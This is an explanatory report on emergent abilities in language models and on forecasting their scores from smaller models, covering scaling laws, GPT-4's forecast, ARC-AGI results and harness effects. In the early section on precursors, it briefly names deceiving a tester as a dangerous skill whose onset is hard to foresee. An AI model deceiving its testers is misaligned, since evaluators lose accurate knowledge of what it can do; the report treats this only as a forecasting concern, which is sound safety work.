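An abrupt change during training doesn't always produce a jump between small and large models. Induction heads, for example, form in the first 1–2% of training in large models, and Howe found that Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters all acquired induction after about the same number of training tokens. A graph of finished models by size would therefore show no jump, because all of them have the skill, and a threshold would appear only if they were compared with one-layer models.

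Some skills need a network of a minimum size. In *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, Muşat (2024) studied questions that require following a chain of facts, such as finding where David lives when David lives with Charlie, Charlie with Bob, Bob with Alice, and Alice in Switzerland. Under simplifying assumptions, Muşat proved that a transformer needs at least log₃(2D) layers to follow D links without writing out intermediate steps, so five links need at least three layers. Muşat calls this a very strong counterargument to the claim that emergent abilities are a mirage, because changing the metric cannot give a network a skill that it has too few layers to perform.

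The proof shows that real thresholds can exist, but it doesn't show that they caused the jumps in large models. The minimum number of layers grows very slowly with the number of links. By this formula, ten layers could be enough for more than 29,000 links. Networks may need many more layers in practice, but the proof doesn't establish how many.

Muşat's experiments suggest that training data can matter as much as depth. Networks trained to give only the final answer failed on chains of three links, even with eight layers. When training also rewarded the intermediate answers, networks with enough layers learned the links in order. In one 24-layer network, an induction head formed abruptly after a long period of slow progress, and later heads reused it. Skills that build on each other this way don't fit the quantization model's assumption that frequency alone determines the order of learning.

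Du and colleagues found that models with equal loss get about equal scores, which suggests that training time and size can substitute for each other. If so, developers could learn about a larger model by training a smaller one for longer, except for skills that the smaller model has too few layers to perform.

A more immediate problem is that nobody knows which internal changes come before dangerous skills, such as finding security flaws in software or deceiving a tester. These skills probably depend on many mechanisms, some of which may develop gradually and others abruptly. Howe notes that developers train only one model at the largest scale, so they have no comparable runs in which the skill failed to appear and can't measure how often a warning sign gives a false alarm. Researchers found the precursors of modular addition and induction by taking apart networks that already had those skills,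 which isn't possible for a skill that no model has yet.

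## How well can small models forecast a larger model's scores?

Forecasters work mostly from test scores because they don't know which precursors to look for inside a model. They test small models, fit a curve to the results and extend it to a larger model. These forecasts have sometimes been very accurate, but nearly always for skills the small models already had to some degree.

### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

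OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known success. OpenAI first forecast GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code, which was not in the training data, by fitting a standard scaling law to models trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made this forecast shortly after training began, without using any results from the run, and it closely matched the final loss.

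The second forecast was for HumanEval, a benchmark in which models write short Python functions. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI fitted this formula to models with 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute or less:

−(average of ln(pass rate)) = α · C^(−k)

Here α and k are positive constants. OpenAI registered its predictions before training ended, using only information it had before training began. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The report shows the result for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. OpenAI says the other forecasts were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

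The hardest problems can dominate the average because of the logarithm. A pass rate of one half adds 0.69 to the total before averaging, a pass rate of 1 in 100,000 adds 11.5, and a pass rate of zero makes the total infinite. Measuring very low pass rates also takes a huge number of attempts. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once. It suspected that the formula holds for all the problems but could not check.

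OpenAI's method excludes problems that no small model ever solves. Sudden success on those problems would surprise people, so the forecast is limited evidence about jumps. The result does show that a skill small models barely have can grow predictably over a thousandfold increase in compute.

Even a correct forecast of the average logarithm of the pass rates doesn't determine the ordinary score, which is the average pass rate. If a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, its average pass rate is 50%. A model that solves both 30% of the time has the same average logarithm but an average pass rate of 30%. Grouping the problems by difficulty reduces this uncertainty because pass rates within a group are more alike.

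OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. Its example was Hindsight Neglect, a task in which a model must judge whether a bet was sensible, regardless of how it turned out. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse on the task than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Outsiders can't repeat the successful forecasts because OpenAI didn't publish GPT-4's size, training compute or training method.

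### From a likely answer to a right one

Multiple-choice tests add a difficulty that HumanEval doesn't have. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced it by following single questions through the calculation that produces a score. They used five model families, with up to 13 billion parameters, and twelve benchmarks. The calculation has four steps:

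1. Take the log-likelihood of the right option, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it among everything the model could write next.
2. Convert this into an ordinary probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of all the listed options, which gives the right option's share.
4. Score the question as correct if the right option has the largest share, and as wrong otherwise.

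At each step, the researchers measured how strongly each question's result correlated with training compute across the models in a family. ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, was typical. At the first step, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75. The second step did not change rank correlations, because it leaves the models in the same order. The third step, which brings in the wrong answer options, reduced the share of questions above 0.75 to about 40%, and the fourth step reduced the correlations further.

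As an invented example, suppose a question asks which gas plants take in to make sugar. The options are carbon dioxide, oxygen, nitrogen and hydrogen. Three models of increasing size give these probabilities:

| Model | Carbon dioxide | Oxygen | Other two together | Carbon dioxide's share | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 50% | Right |
| Medium | 2% | 5% | 1% | 25% | Wrong |
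| Large | 4% | 3% | 1% | 50% | Right |

The log-likelihood of carbon dioxide rises evenly, from −4.6 to −3.9 to −3.2, so a forecaster could extend that line and predict a probability of 8% for the next model. But the answer goes from right to wrong and back to right, because the probability of oxygen rises faster at first and then falls. To predict whether the next model will be right, the forecaster also has to predict the probability it will assign to oxygen.

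A model always answers correctly if it gives the right option more than 50% of the probability, but it may not if the share is lower. In an example from Schaeffer and colleagues, the right option has 40%. The model answers correctly if the three wrong options have 20% each, and incorrectly if one of them has the whole 60%. Averaging over many questions doesn't remove this problem. If the right option had 40% on every question in a benchmark, accuracy could still be anything from 0% to 100%.

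The researchers hoped to find a pattern in the wrong options that forecasters could use, but found only a weak one. The probabilities of right and wrong options usually rose together as compute increased. However, for the same probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones could differ by several orders of magnitude. The researchers suggest fitting a separate curve to every wrong option on every question, and leave open whether such curves would extrapolate. Their study measured correlations, not forecasts, so it explains why forecasting is hard but doesn't show how large the errors are.

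The Brier score didn't restore the lost correlation because it also depends on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong options. A continuous metric can therefore make a curve look smoother without making it much easier to predict. HumanEval avoids this dependence on wrong options because the model writes its own answer instead of choosing from a list, which may be part of the reason OpenAI's forecast worked.

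### How often a simple curve fits

OpenAI chose the benchmark for its published forecast, so the forecast's success is weak evidence of how often forecasts work in general. The reanalysis by Lourie and colleagues is better evidence. They found a simple trend on 18 of 46 tasks (39%) from an earlier study of scaling. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell (or the reverse), jumped suddenly, were very noisy, or showed no trend.

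Some of the 28 tasks might be predictable with a different formula, such as an S-shaped curve. The 39% counts only the tasks that follow the simplest kind of law, so the share that can be forecast may be higher. The original study reported clearer trends when it averaged scores over dozens of tasks. Such averages help a developer judge whether a model will be better overall, but they don't help a safety team that needs to know about one particular skill.

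The text used to measure loss can also change which training data looks better. Researchers can't compare models trained on different collections of text by their training losses, because the models were predicting different text, so they measure each model's loss on the same text. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two large collections, C4 and RedPajama, using CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. RedPajama looked better when they measured loss on C4, but C4 looked better when they measured loss on computer code, even though the models and their CoQA scores were the same in both comparisons.

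The likely reason is that RedPajama contains a good deal of code, while C4 contains very little. A model trained on C4 has a high loss on code even if it understands English well, so it scores higher on CoQA than its loss would suggest. Whatever the reason, a forecaster who predicts scores from loss would get different forecasts depending on a choice with no obvious right answer.

Whether a task looks predictable also depends on how it is tested and on which models. The researchers compared ten tasks that appeared in two studies and showed three whose trends differed. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, followed a clean curve in one study but went up and down in the other, which gave models fewer answer options. Scores on the reading test BoolQ seemed to have no trend in one study because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. All this evidence comes from two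 research projects, which may share biases. Better methods might also make more tasks predictable.

### Loss is harder to forecast than it looks

Most of these methods assume that a large model's loss is easy to predict. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Small-Scale Experiments* that this depends on tuning the small models extensively. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the laws on models with up to 268 million. At each size they tried many combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, and kept the best ones. They found no usable law with 4 or 16 combinations, a visible but imprecise one with 64, and an accurate one only with 256.

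Small models need this search because few settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best possible loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A badly tuned small model distorts the measured improvement with size.

Even well-tuned laws held for only about a tenfold increase in size. Beyond that, fits to separate samples of runs produced very different forecasts, mainly because they gave different estimates of the irreducible loss, the part that more compute can't remove. Suppose the loss is 4.0 for one model and 3.0 for another with 100 times the compute. A power law can fit both points exactly with an irreducible loss of either 1.0 or 2.0. With 1.0, it predicts a loss of 2.33 after another hundredfold increase in compute and 1.89 after one more. With 2.0, it predicts 2.50 and 2.25, so the gap between the forecasts grows with compute.

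OpenAI's forecast across a 10,000-fold increase in compute is impressive by comparison, but OpenAI had made predictable scaling a main goal of the project and designed methods for it. Other developers can't assume the same accuracy, and neither can OpenAI if it changes how it trains its models.

### Better forecasts for skills already improving

Several newer methods reduce the errors. Krajewski and colleagues predict accuracy directly from training budget, which removes one source of error, but their method still needs an existing trend to extrapolate. Patel and colleagues point out that most forecasting methods need either a family of models at several sizes or scores clearly better than chance.

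*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* replaces the formula with a small neural network, which learned how scores tend to develop from the records of 144 other training runs. The models in those runs had 90 million to 1 billion parameters. The network predicts accuracy for the last 80% of a new run from the accuracies in the first 20% and the probabilities that the model being trained gives to individual words in a sample of text.

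Across 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for S-shaped curves fitted to each task. The comparison favored the curves, because the researchers gave them the model's true loss at each later point. The network also worked on models of up to 12 billion parameters and on one with a different architecture, where the error of the S-shaped curves was about four times as high as on familiar models. About 90% of the improvement came from using past accuracies and a flexible network, and the rest came from using individual word probabilities.

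The network also estimates its uncertainty. It gave ranges that should have contained 80% of the later scores, and they contained 77.6%. Such ranges can help a developer decide whether to continue a training run.

However, an average error can hide a missed jump. If a method were wrong by 1 point on 65 tasks and by 66 points on the last one, its average error would still be about 2 points. The paper gives separate results for ten common benchmarks, and none shows a miss that large. The largest average error among them was 5.3 points, on BoolQ. But the main results don't separate tasks that jumped from tasks that rose gradually. The forecasts also start when the run is already under way, so a developer can't use them before training to predict what a model will do. The last scores they predict are at only about five times the compute used in the first fifth of the run.

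Patel and colleagues extrapolated further, using results from the first 80,000 training steps of a 7-billion-parameter model to predict its accuracy at step 1.4 million, after about 18 times as much compute. Their method has a model read expert solutions and records measures such as how often the expert's next word or symbol is among the model's top guesses. A model can follow a good solution this way long before it can write one. To make this prediction, the researchers calculated 80 such measures and chose the one that extrapolated best within the early part of training.

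These are the errors in percentage points for five of the ten benchmarks, and the average for all ten:

| Benchmark | From expert solutions | From loss | From compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| MMLU | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| BoolQ | 3.7 | 11.1 | 3.4 |
| ARC Easy | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| Average of ten | 2.4 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

The new method was better on average, but on some benchmarks it did worse than loss or compute, which gave a nearly perfect forecast. Some of these near-perfect results may be luck, because there was only one forecast per benchmark. A forecaster also wouldn't know in advance which method to trust.

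All of this evidence comes from one training run of one model. On harder reasoning benchmarks, the researchers extrapolated their measure over about four times the compute but did not try to forecast the scores. They also did not test whether the forecasts carry over from small models to large ones or can predict a sudden jump.

The method did especially well at choosing between collections of training text. More than 85% of the time, it correctly predicted which of two collections would produce the better 1-billion-parameter model, using tiny models that needed about 1/100,000 of the compute. Ranking two options is easier than predicting a score, because an error that affects both equally doesn't change their order. However, safety thresholds usually depend on the score rather than the ranking.

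### Measuring success below the floor

When a small model scores zero, a forecaster can sample its answers repeatedly to find successes too rare for an ordinary test to detect. Hu and colleagues do this with a method they call PassUntil. They then fit a separate curve to each question, which helps when some questions become solvable much earlier than others.

To save computation, they stop sampling after only one or two right answers, so the estimate for a single question is very rough. Suppose a model's true success rate is 1% and the tester stops at the first success. In nine cases out of ten, the test will end between the 5th and the 300th attempt, giving an estimate between 20% and 0.3%. Averaging over many questions reduces the noise, but that doesn't help when forecasting a single dangerous task.

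A related approach counts a question as solved if at least one of k attempts is right, a score called pass@k. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a pass@1 of 0.1% on it, but a pass@1,000 of 63%. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) fits pass@k on the maths word problems of GSM8K with a version of OpenAI's formula:

−ln(pass@k) = E₀ + C₀ / C^α

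Here C is training compute, and E₀, C₀ and α are constants that depend on k. As k increases, α gets larger, so the gap between the score and its limit closes faster with compute. Forecasters can therefore change how predictable a score is by changing the number of attempts, an option they don't have with pretraining loss. But a forecast for 1,000 attempts doesn't apply to a single attempt, and it is most relevant to tasks where each answer is easy to check, such as by testing whether a program runs.

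Both methods still need some successes to measure. They can also miss a change in the rate of improvement, like the acceleration that Hu and colleagues found on some unusual BIG-bench tasks.

### Forecasting a jump from models at chance

Forecasters can also get more data from models that other people have already trained. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan and colleagues (2024) combined data from about 100 public models from many families. A single curve relating compute to scores doesn't fit all of these models, because some developers get much more ability from the same compute than others. The researchers instead used standard benchmarks to estimate a few general abilities for each model, then predicted its score on a new task from those abilities.

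For example, suppose one model family needs 10^22 FLOP to reach a given level of general ability and another needs three times as much. Their scores on a new task would form two separate curves when plotted against compute, but should form a single curve when plotted against general ability. Forecasters can then use many models near the threshold, where the graphs from 2022 had wide gaps. Ruan and colleagues report that several emergent abilities followed a smooth S-shaped curve and could be predicted from smaller models. They also report using simpler benchmarks to predict precisely how well GPT-4 performs as an agent, carrying out tasks in several steps.

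This is direct evidence that some apparent jumps are predictable. It depends on the assumption that model families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into the same few abilities. A model trained in a new way could break that assumption, as the first reasoning models did for the comparison method tested on early 2025.

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to predict when better models would start to succeed at a task, using only models that scored at or near chance on it. They finetuned these models, which means training a finished model a little further on examples of one task. They found that finetuned models begin to succeed at a higher pretraining loss, and so when they are weaker, than models that only see a few examples in the prompt. More finetuning data moves this threshold further towards weak models.

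The researchers describe each threshold with a line that is flat and then rises:

score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's pretraining loss, E is the loss at which the score starts to rise, B is the score before that point, and A is the steepness of the rise. They then fit how E depends on the number of finetuning examples D:

E(D) = k · (ln D)^α + c

To forecast the threshold without finetuning, they set D to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt. With invented values of k = 0.1, α = 1 and c = 1.6, the threshold is 2.29 with 1,000 finetuning examples, 2.06 with 100, and 1.76 with the five examples in a prompt. A model with a loss of 2.0 would fail the ordinary test but succeed after finetuning on 100 examples, so the forecaster would know that the skill was fairly close to appearing without finetuning.

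Snell and colleagues fitted the method to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model and checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They used MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, which tests whether a model can recognize grammatical sentences. All four forecasts were well within 0.1 of the true threshold in loss. The researchers then removed the most trained checkpoints to see how early the method could work. It still forecast successfully with up to 4.3 times less compute than the first successful model on MMLU, 3.9 times less on GSM8K, 2.3 times less on CoLA and 1.9 times less on CommonsenseQA.

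Those ranges are short enough for an error of 0.1 to matter. The researchers estimate that lowering the loss of Meta's 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 by 0.15 would take a model with about 325 billion parameters, 4.6 times as many. On the same curve, lowering it by 0.1 would take nearly three times as many parameters as LLaMA 2 has. Loss falls faster with size among small models, so the same error corresponds to a smaller difference in size there. Near the largest models, the error could be as large as the advance warning the forecast provides.

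Snell and colleagues also made the test easier by choosing the four benchmarks because larger models were already known to succeed on them. They didn't include tasks on which larger models stayed at chance, so the study doesn't show how often the method would predict a jump that never comes. The method also needs training examples for the skill, typically a few hundred. The researchers doubt that finetuning on one task will work as well for agents that have to combine many skills.

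They did make one forecast for a skill that none of the models had. On APPS, a difficult programming benchmark, the three LLaMA 2 models solved between 0.04% and 0.16% of the problems. They predicted that a model trained on the same data would start to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody could check this, because no such model existed.

Snell and colleagues acknowledge that their range, about four times the compute, falls far short of the factor of 1,000 in OpenAI's forecast, which concerned problems that small models could already solve. It is also smaller than the gap between some past models. Four-digit addition first appeared in the largest GPT-3 model, which used about 14 times as much compute as the next largest, so a method with a fourfold range could not have reliably predicted it from the smaller model.

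## What if the gain comes from new training or tools rather than size?

Forecasts from small models to large ones rely on the developer making the next model in much the same way as the last. In the S-shaped formula that turns loss into a score, with the same invented values as before (k = 10, L₀ = 2.0 and a guessing score of 25%), a base model with a loss of 2.2 scores 34%. If a new kind of post-training moves the halfway point L₀ from 2.0 to 2.4, the same base model scores 91%, although its loss and its pretraining compute haven't changed. A forecaster couldn't have predicted this jump from the earlier scores, which all came from models without the new training.

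Snell and colleagues found that finetuning lets weaker models succeed at a task, though the effect was modest. Since 2024, developers have used other methods with much larger effects.

### How the same base model can score higher

Reinforcement learning on reasoning uses problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths questions and coding tasks. The model writes many attempts at each problem, the program marks them, and the developer adjusts the model to make the reasoning in successful attempts more likely. Suppose a base model has a 1% chance of solving a certain kind of problem on each attempt, and training raises that to 50%. Its score on an ordinary test of those problems would jump from about 1% to about 50%. But the base model already had a 63% chance of solving any such problem at least once in 100 attempts, so in this case training made an existing ability more reliable.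 Whether training can also create a new ability is harder to establish, because a model that never succeeds in testing may still have a success rate too low to observe.

Users can also let a finished model do more work on each question. It can write out more steps, go back and correct its mistakes, or produce many answers and pick the most common one. This is called test-time compute, and it can get around some limits of size. For example, Muşat's minimum number of layers applies when a network follows a chain of facts without writing anything down. A shallower network can follow one link, write down the result, and continue from there.

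*Agentic Large Language Models* defines an agentic model as a language model plus a harness, the code that builds its prompts, calls its tools and keeps track of its state. The harness matters most on long tasks, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once and the harness largely determines which earlier information it sees. A harness can also run programs that the model writes and return the results, so the model can test a guess and correct it.

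All of these methods can create an elicitation gap, a difference between a model's test score and what it could do with better training, prompting or tools.

### Equal compute, unequal scores

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, examined how much post-training can raise the scores of models with the same pretraining compute. They used scores from about 7,000 models and model versions on six benchmarks. Many of these share a base model, and therefore a pretraining budget, but have very different scores. The researchers estimated the score that 98% of models at each budget fall below, rather than the average, and treated it as what a developer can attain with good post-training. The curve they fitted has the same S shape as the formula that turns loss into a score, but it depends on the logarithm of pretraining compute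 and can level off below a perfect score.

They fitted this curve to models from one period and tested it on models from the next, with the last period ending in March 2025. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. An error of two points can still mean that twice as many new models beat the curve as intended, 4% instead of 2%. The test also covered only the range of compute that both periods shared, so it doesn't show whether the curve can forecast a larger model.

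In mathematics, the score attainable at a given scale kept rising. Using parameters instead of compute to measure scale, Zhang and colleagues estimated that the attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model on the hardest questions in MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 3% at the start of their data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that depends more on knowledge than MATH does, it rose from 15% to 52%. Base models were already close to the attainable score on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH, which suggests that post-training helped much more with mathematics. Leaked test questions could produce a similar pattern. The researchers found no clear evidence of this in frontier models' results on a newer maths competition, but they couldn't rule out a modest effect.

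Given the paper's estimate of how much size helped at the end of the period, a model would need roughly 3,600 times as many parameters to match the MATH gain through size alone, and about 50 times as many to match the MMLU-Pro gain. Given its estimate for the start of the period, when size helped less, matching the MATH gain would take tens of billions of times as many. These calculations are rough, and part of the gain probably came from better pretraining data rather than post-training. But they show that there is no fixed conversion between method and size, so a claim that some technique is "worth ten times the compute" holds only for a particular task and a particular starting curve of score against size.

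The paper acknowledges that a new kind of training could raise the whole curve. A forecaster would notice because too many new models would score above the old one, but only after those models had been built and tested.

### ARC-AGI before and after reasoning models

The best public record of such changes comes from ARC-AGI, the ARC Prize Foundation's series of three benchmarks. The first two consist of visual puzzles, each showing a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. PaLM and every earlier model in the BIG-bench comparison had failed on the original set, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus.

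In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o, a large conventional model, scored about 5% on ARC-AGI-1. That December, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% with 6 attempts at each puzzle. ARC Prize first estimated the cost at about $20 per puzzle, and later at about $200. With 1,024 attempts per puzzle, and about 172 times the computation, the preview scored 87.5%. The increase from 75.7% to 87.5% came entirely from the extra test-time compute. The gain over GPT-4o is harder to attribute, partly because OpenAI had also trained the preview on some of the benchmark's public puzzles.

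ARC Prize (2025) later described reasoning systems as a new technology on a par with the invention of language models. If someone had fitted a curve of score against pretraining compute for models up to GPT-4o, it would have been nearly flat and would have included no term for such a technology.

ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles, brought scores back down. The released version of o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025, but by July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 92.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Some of the gains came from better harnesses, the software used to run a model. In December 2025 the startup Poetiq reached 75% on the public puzzles by running OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in its own harness, as The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reported. The result was about 15 points above the previous best and cost less than $8 per puzzle.

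Small, cheap systems improved as well. ARC Prize also runs an annual competition with strict limits on computing power. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports a winning score of 24% on ARC-AGI-2, at about $0.20 per puzzle. It identifies the year's main theme as the "refinement loop", in which a system proposes a solution, checks it and uses the feedback to improve it. A year later the winning score was 91.25%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). The same paper mentions a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard. GPT-3 has about 2,300 times as many parameters. A specialised puzzle solver's score is weak evidence of general ability, but it shows that size can be a poor guide to performance on a single benchmark.

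### The same model with a better memory

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, uses interactive games. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. A player who wins with more actions than a human baseline earns fewer points. People can solve all the games, although OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public ones.

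Every frontier model scored below 1% at launch, as The Decoder reported. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, got 0.50% after ARC Prize revised its figures in April. Later scores depend heavily on the harness:

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
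| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model chooses which notes to carry forward from one action to the next. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between actions and compresses a long history into a summary (called compaction).

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two problems with the official harness as it ran GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, the model's score on the public games rose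 from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

OpenAI has an interest in showing that its model can do better than its official score. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it leaves out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. But OpenAI used the same model throughout, so its experiment is good evidence that memory was limiting the score.

ARC Prize studied 160 game runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors, ARC-AGI-3 analysis* attributed scores below 1% to three kinds of reasoning error. OpenAI's researchers later saw similar confusion in GPT-5.6 Sol but traced much of it to the harness. No one could have determined from the low scores alone how much of the failure was due to the model.

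### What the gap between 62.7% and 99.9% measures

For GPT-6 Astra, the gap measures how much better the model plays when it can use the memory features that OpenAI designed for it. Size doesn't explain the gap, since the model is the same, and neither does more thinking. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens on the games that Astra solved under both harnesses.

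The same page reports that under the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% with low reasoning effort and 62.7% with the maximum. It scored 35.2% with reasoning turned off, so more effort didn't always help. Under the Provider Adapter it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, although scores this close to the ceiling would hide most differences. The low-effort Standard run also cost more than the maximum-effort one, at $38,166 against $26,098.

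The Standard harness is better for comparing models, and the Provider Adapter is closer to what customers get, because OpenAI uses the same kind of memory in its products. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that much of the launch coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The like-for-like figure for Astra is 62.7%, which is still eight times Sol's score.

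Even the Standard harness has changed slightly. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, which announced a score of 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, links to a new default prompt that explicitly tells the model it can carry notes forward. The new prompt may have raised later scores a little, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were both released after the change, and their scores still differed by a factor of four.

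The choice of harness can change which model scores highest. In late 2026, according to Faisal, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% on the Standard harness and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%. In ARC Prize's table of results, which doesn't label the harness, GPT-6.2 Astra leads with 100% and Fable 5.2 has 97.7%.

Claude Opus 5 is the most troubling case for safety testing. It scored 30.2% in the official test in July. TNW reports that the same model later cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia, and Strands Agents, which makes a competing harness, claims a score of 99.95%. If these results hold up on hidden games, a model that people had been using since July could do far more with a better harness than its official score suggested.

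Results on the public games call for caution because developers can fit a harness to those games. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a harness they had built around a few of them, its score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game.

Better tools can also help with physical tasks. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) describes an experiment in which Astra controlled robot arms that had to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts with the original control software and in all 10 with software that let it adjust speeds and send several commands at once. The median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. Twenty attempts are too few to estimate the size of the effect well, but a difference in success rate this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time if the software had no effect.

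### A change of method is not a phase transition

A sceptic can reply to Wang that none of these jumps is a phase transition. Iron goes through one when it gets hot enough to stop being a magnet, but replacing the iron with copper only changes the material. On this view, ARC-AGI scores jumped because developers changed how they trained and ran their models, and progress under any fixed method may still be smooth.

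The ARC-AGI record can neither refute nor fully confirm this. It contains no series of models that differ only in size. The harness comparisons isolate the effect of memory, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the rise from 7.8% to 62.7% came from a larger model, better training or practice on similar games. ARC Prize called Astra "a noticeable step-function change", although TNW notes that on Artificial Analysis's broader index, Astra only matched the model it replaced.

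If the gain comes from new training or tools rather than size, developers have some reason for reassurance. A company knows when it is introducing a new kind of training and can try it on small models first. It can also test a new harness on models it already has, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers might not be able to run either kind of test before a true phase transition.

Outsiders have less reason to be comfortable, because a regulator may not learn of a new training method until the model is on sale. After that, anyone with access can build a better harness, so a safety test can go out of date even though the model hasn't changed. Experts can also find these gains hard to predict. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected models to keep needing more actions than people, even when they solved a game. About five months later, with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than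 the median human on 96% of levels.

Forecasters therefore need to predict the next model's method as well as its size. In the invented example at the start, the base model scores 34% with the old training and 91% with the new. If a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that the developer will use the new training, the average forecast is about 45%, a score that neither method would produce. Reporting both scores and the probability of each would be more useful, but forecasters usually fit their curves to past scores, which contain no information about that probability.

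## Did the model generations of 2025 and 2026 depart from trend?

Whether recent models departed from trend depends on how researchers measure them. The best models improved at a steady rate on a broad index of benchmarks, but beat the trend on tests of hacking. Nobody can tell whether they departed from trend on the best-known measure of the length of tasks a model can complete, because the newest models are too capable for the test.

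### Forty benchmarks on one scale

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to get around the floors and ceilings of single benchmarks. Its method combines about 40 benchmarks and 200 models. It assigns each model one number for capability, and each benchmark one number for difficulty and one for how quickly scores rise. Leaving out guessing, an S-shaped curve of this kind has the formula:

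score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s is the slope. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.3. Models with capabilities of 140, 150 and 160 score 5%, 50% and 95%. On a harder benchmark with a difficulty of 165 and the same slope, the 160 model scores 18% and a 170 model scores 82%. Because the 160 model has taken both tests, Epoch can use its results to compare the 140 model with the 170 model, even if those two have no test in common.

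Epoch AI estimates that the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, though it warns that its estimates for models from before 2023 are very uncertain. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The trend therefore changed because developers introduced reasoning models, not because conventional models started improving faster.

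There is little sign of another change since then. Epoch AI scores GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150 and GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, at 167, a rise of about 16 points a year. At 14 to 15 points a year, Astra would have scored 165 or 166. The difference is well within the uncertainty for a single model. For example, Epoch scores Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154, with a range of 151.5 to 158.4.

Even Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which caused alarm in the spring of 2026, was not far off the ECI trend, as the AI critic Gary Marcus pointed out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. According to the blogger Zvi in *AI #195*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, matched Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 on the index.

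### How long a task can a model finish?

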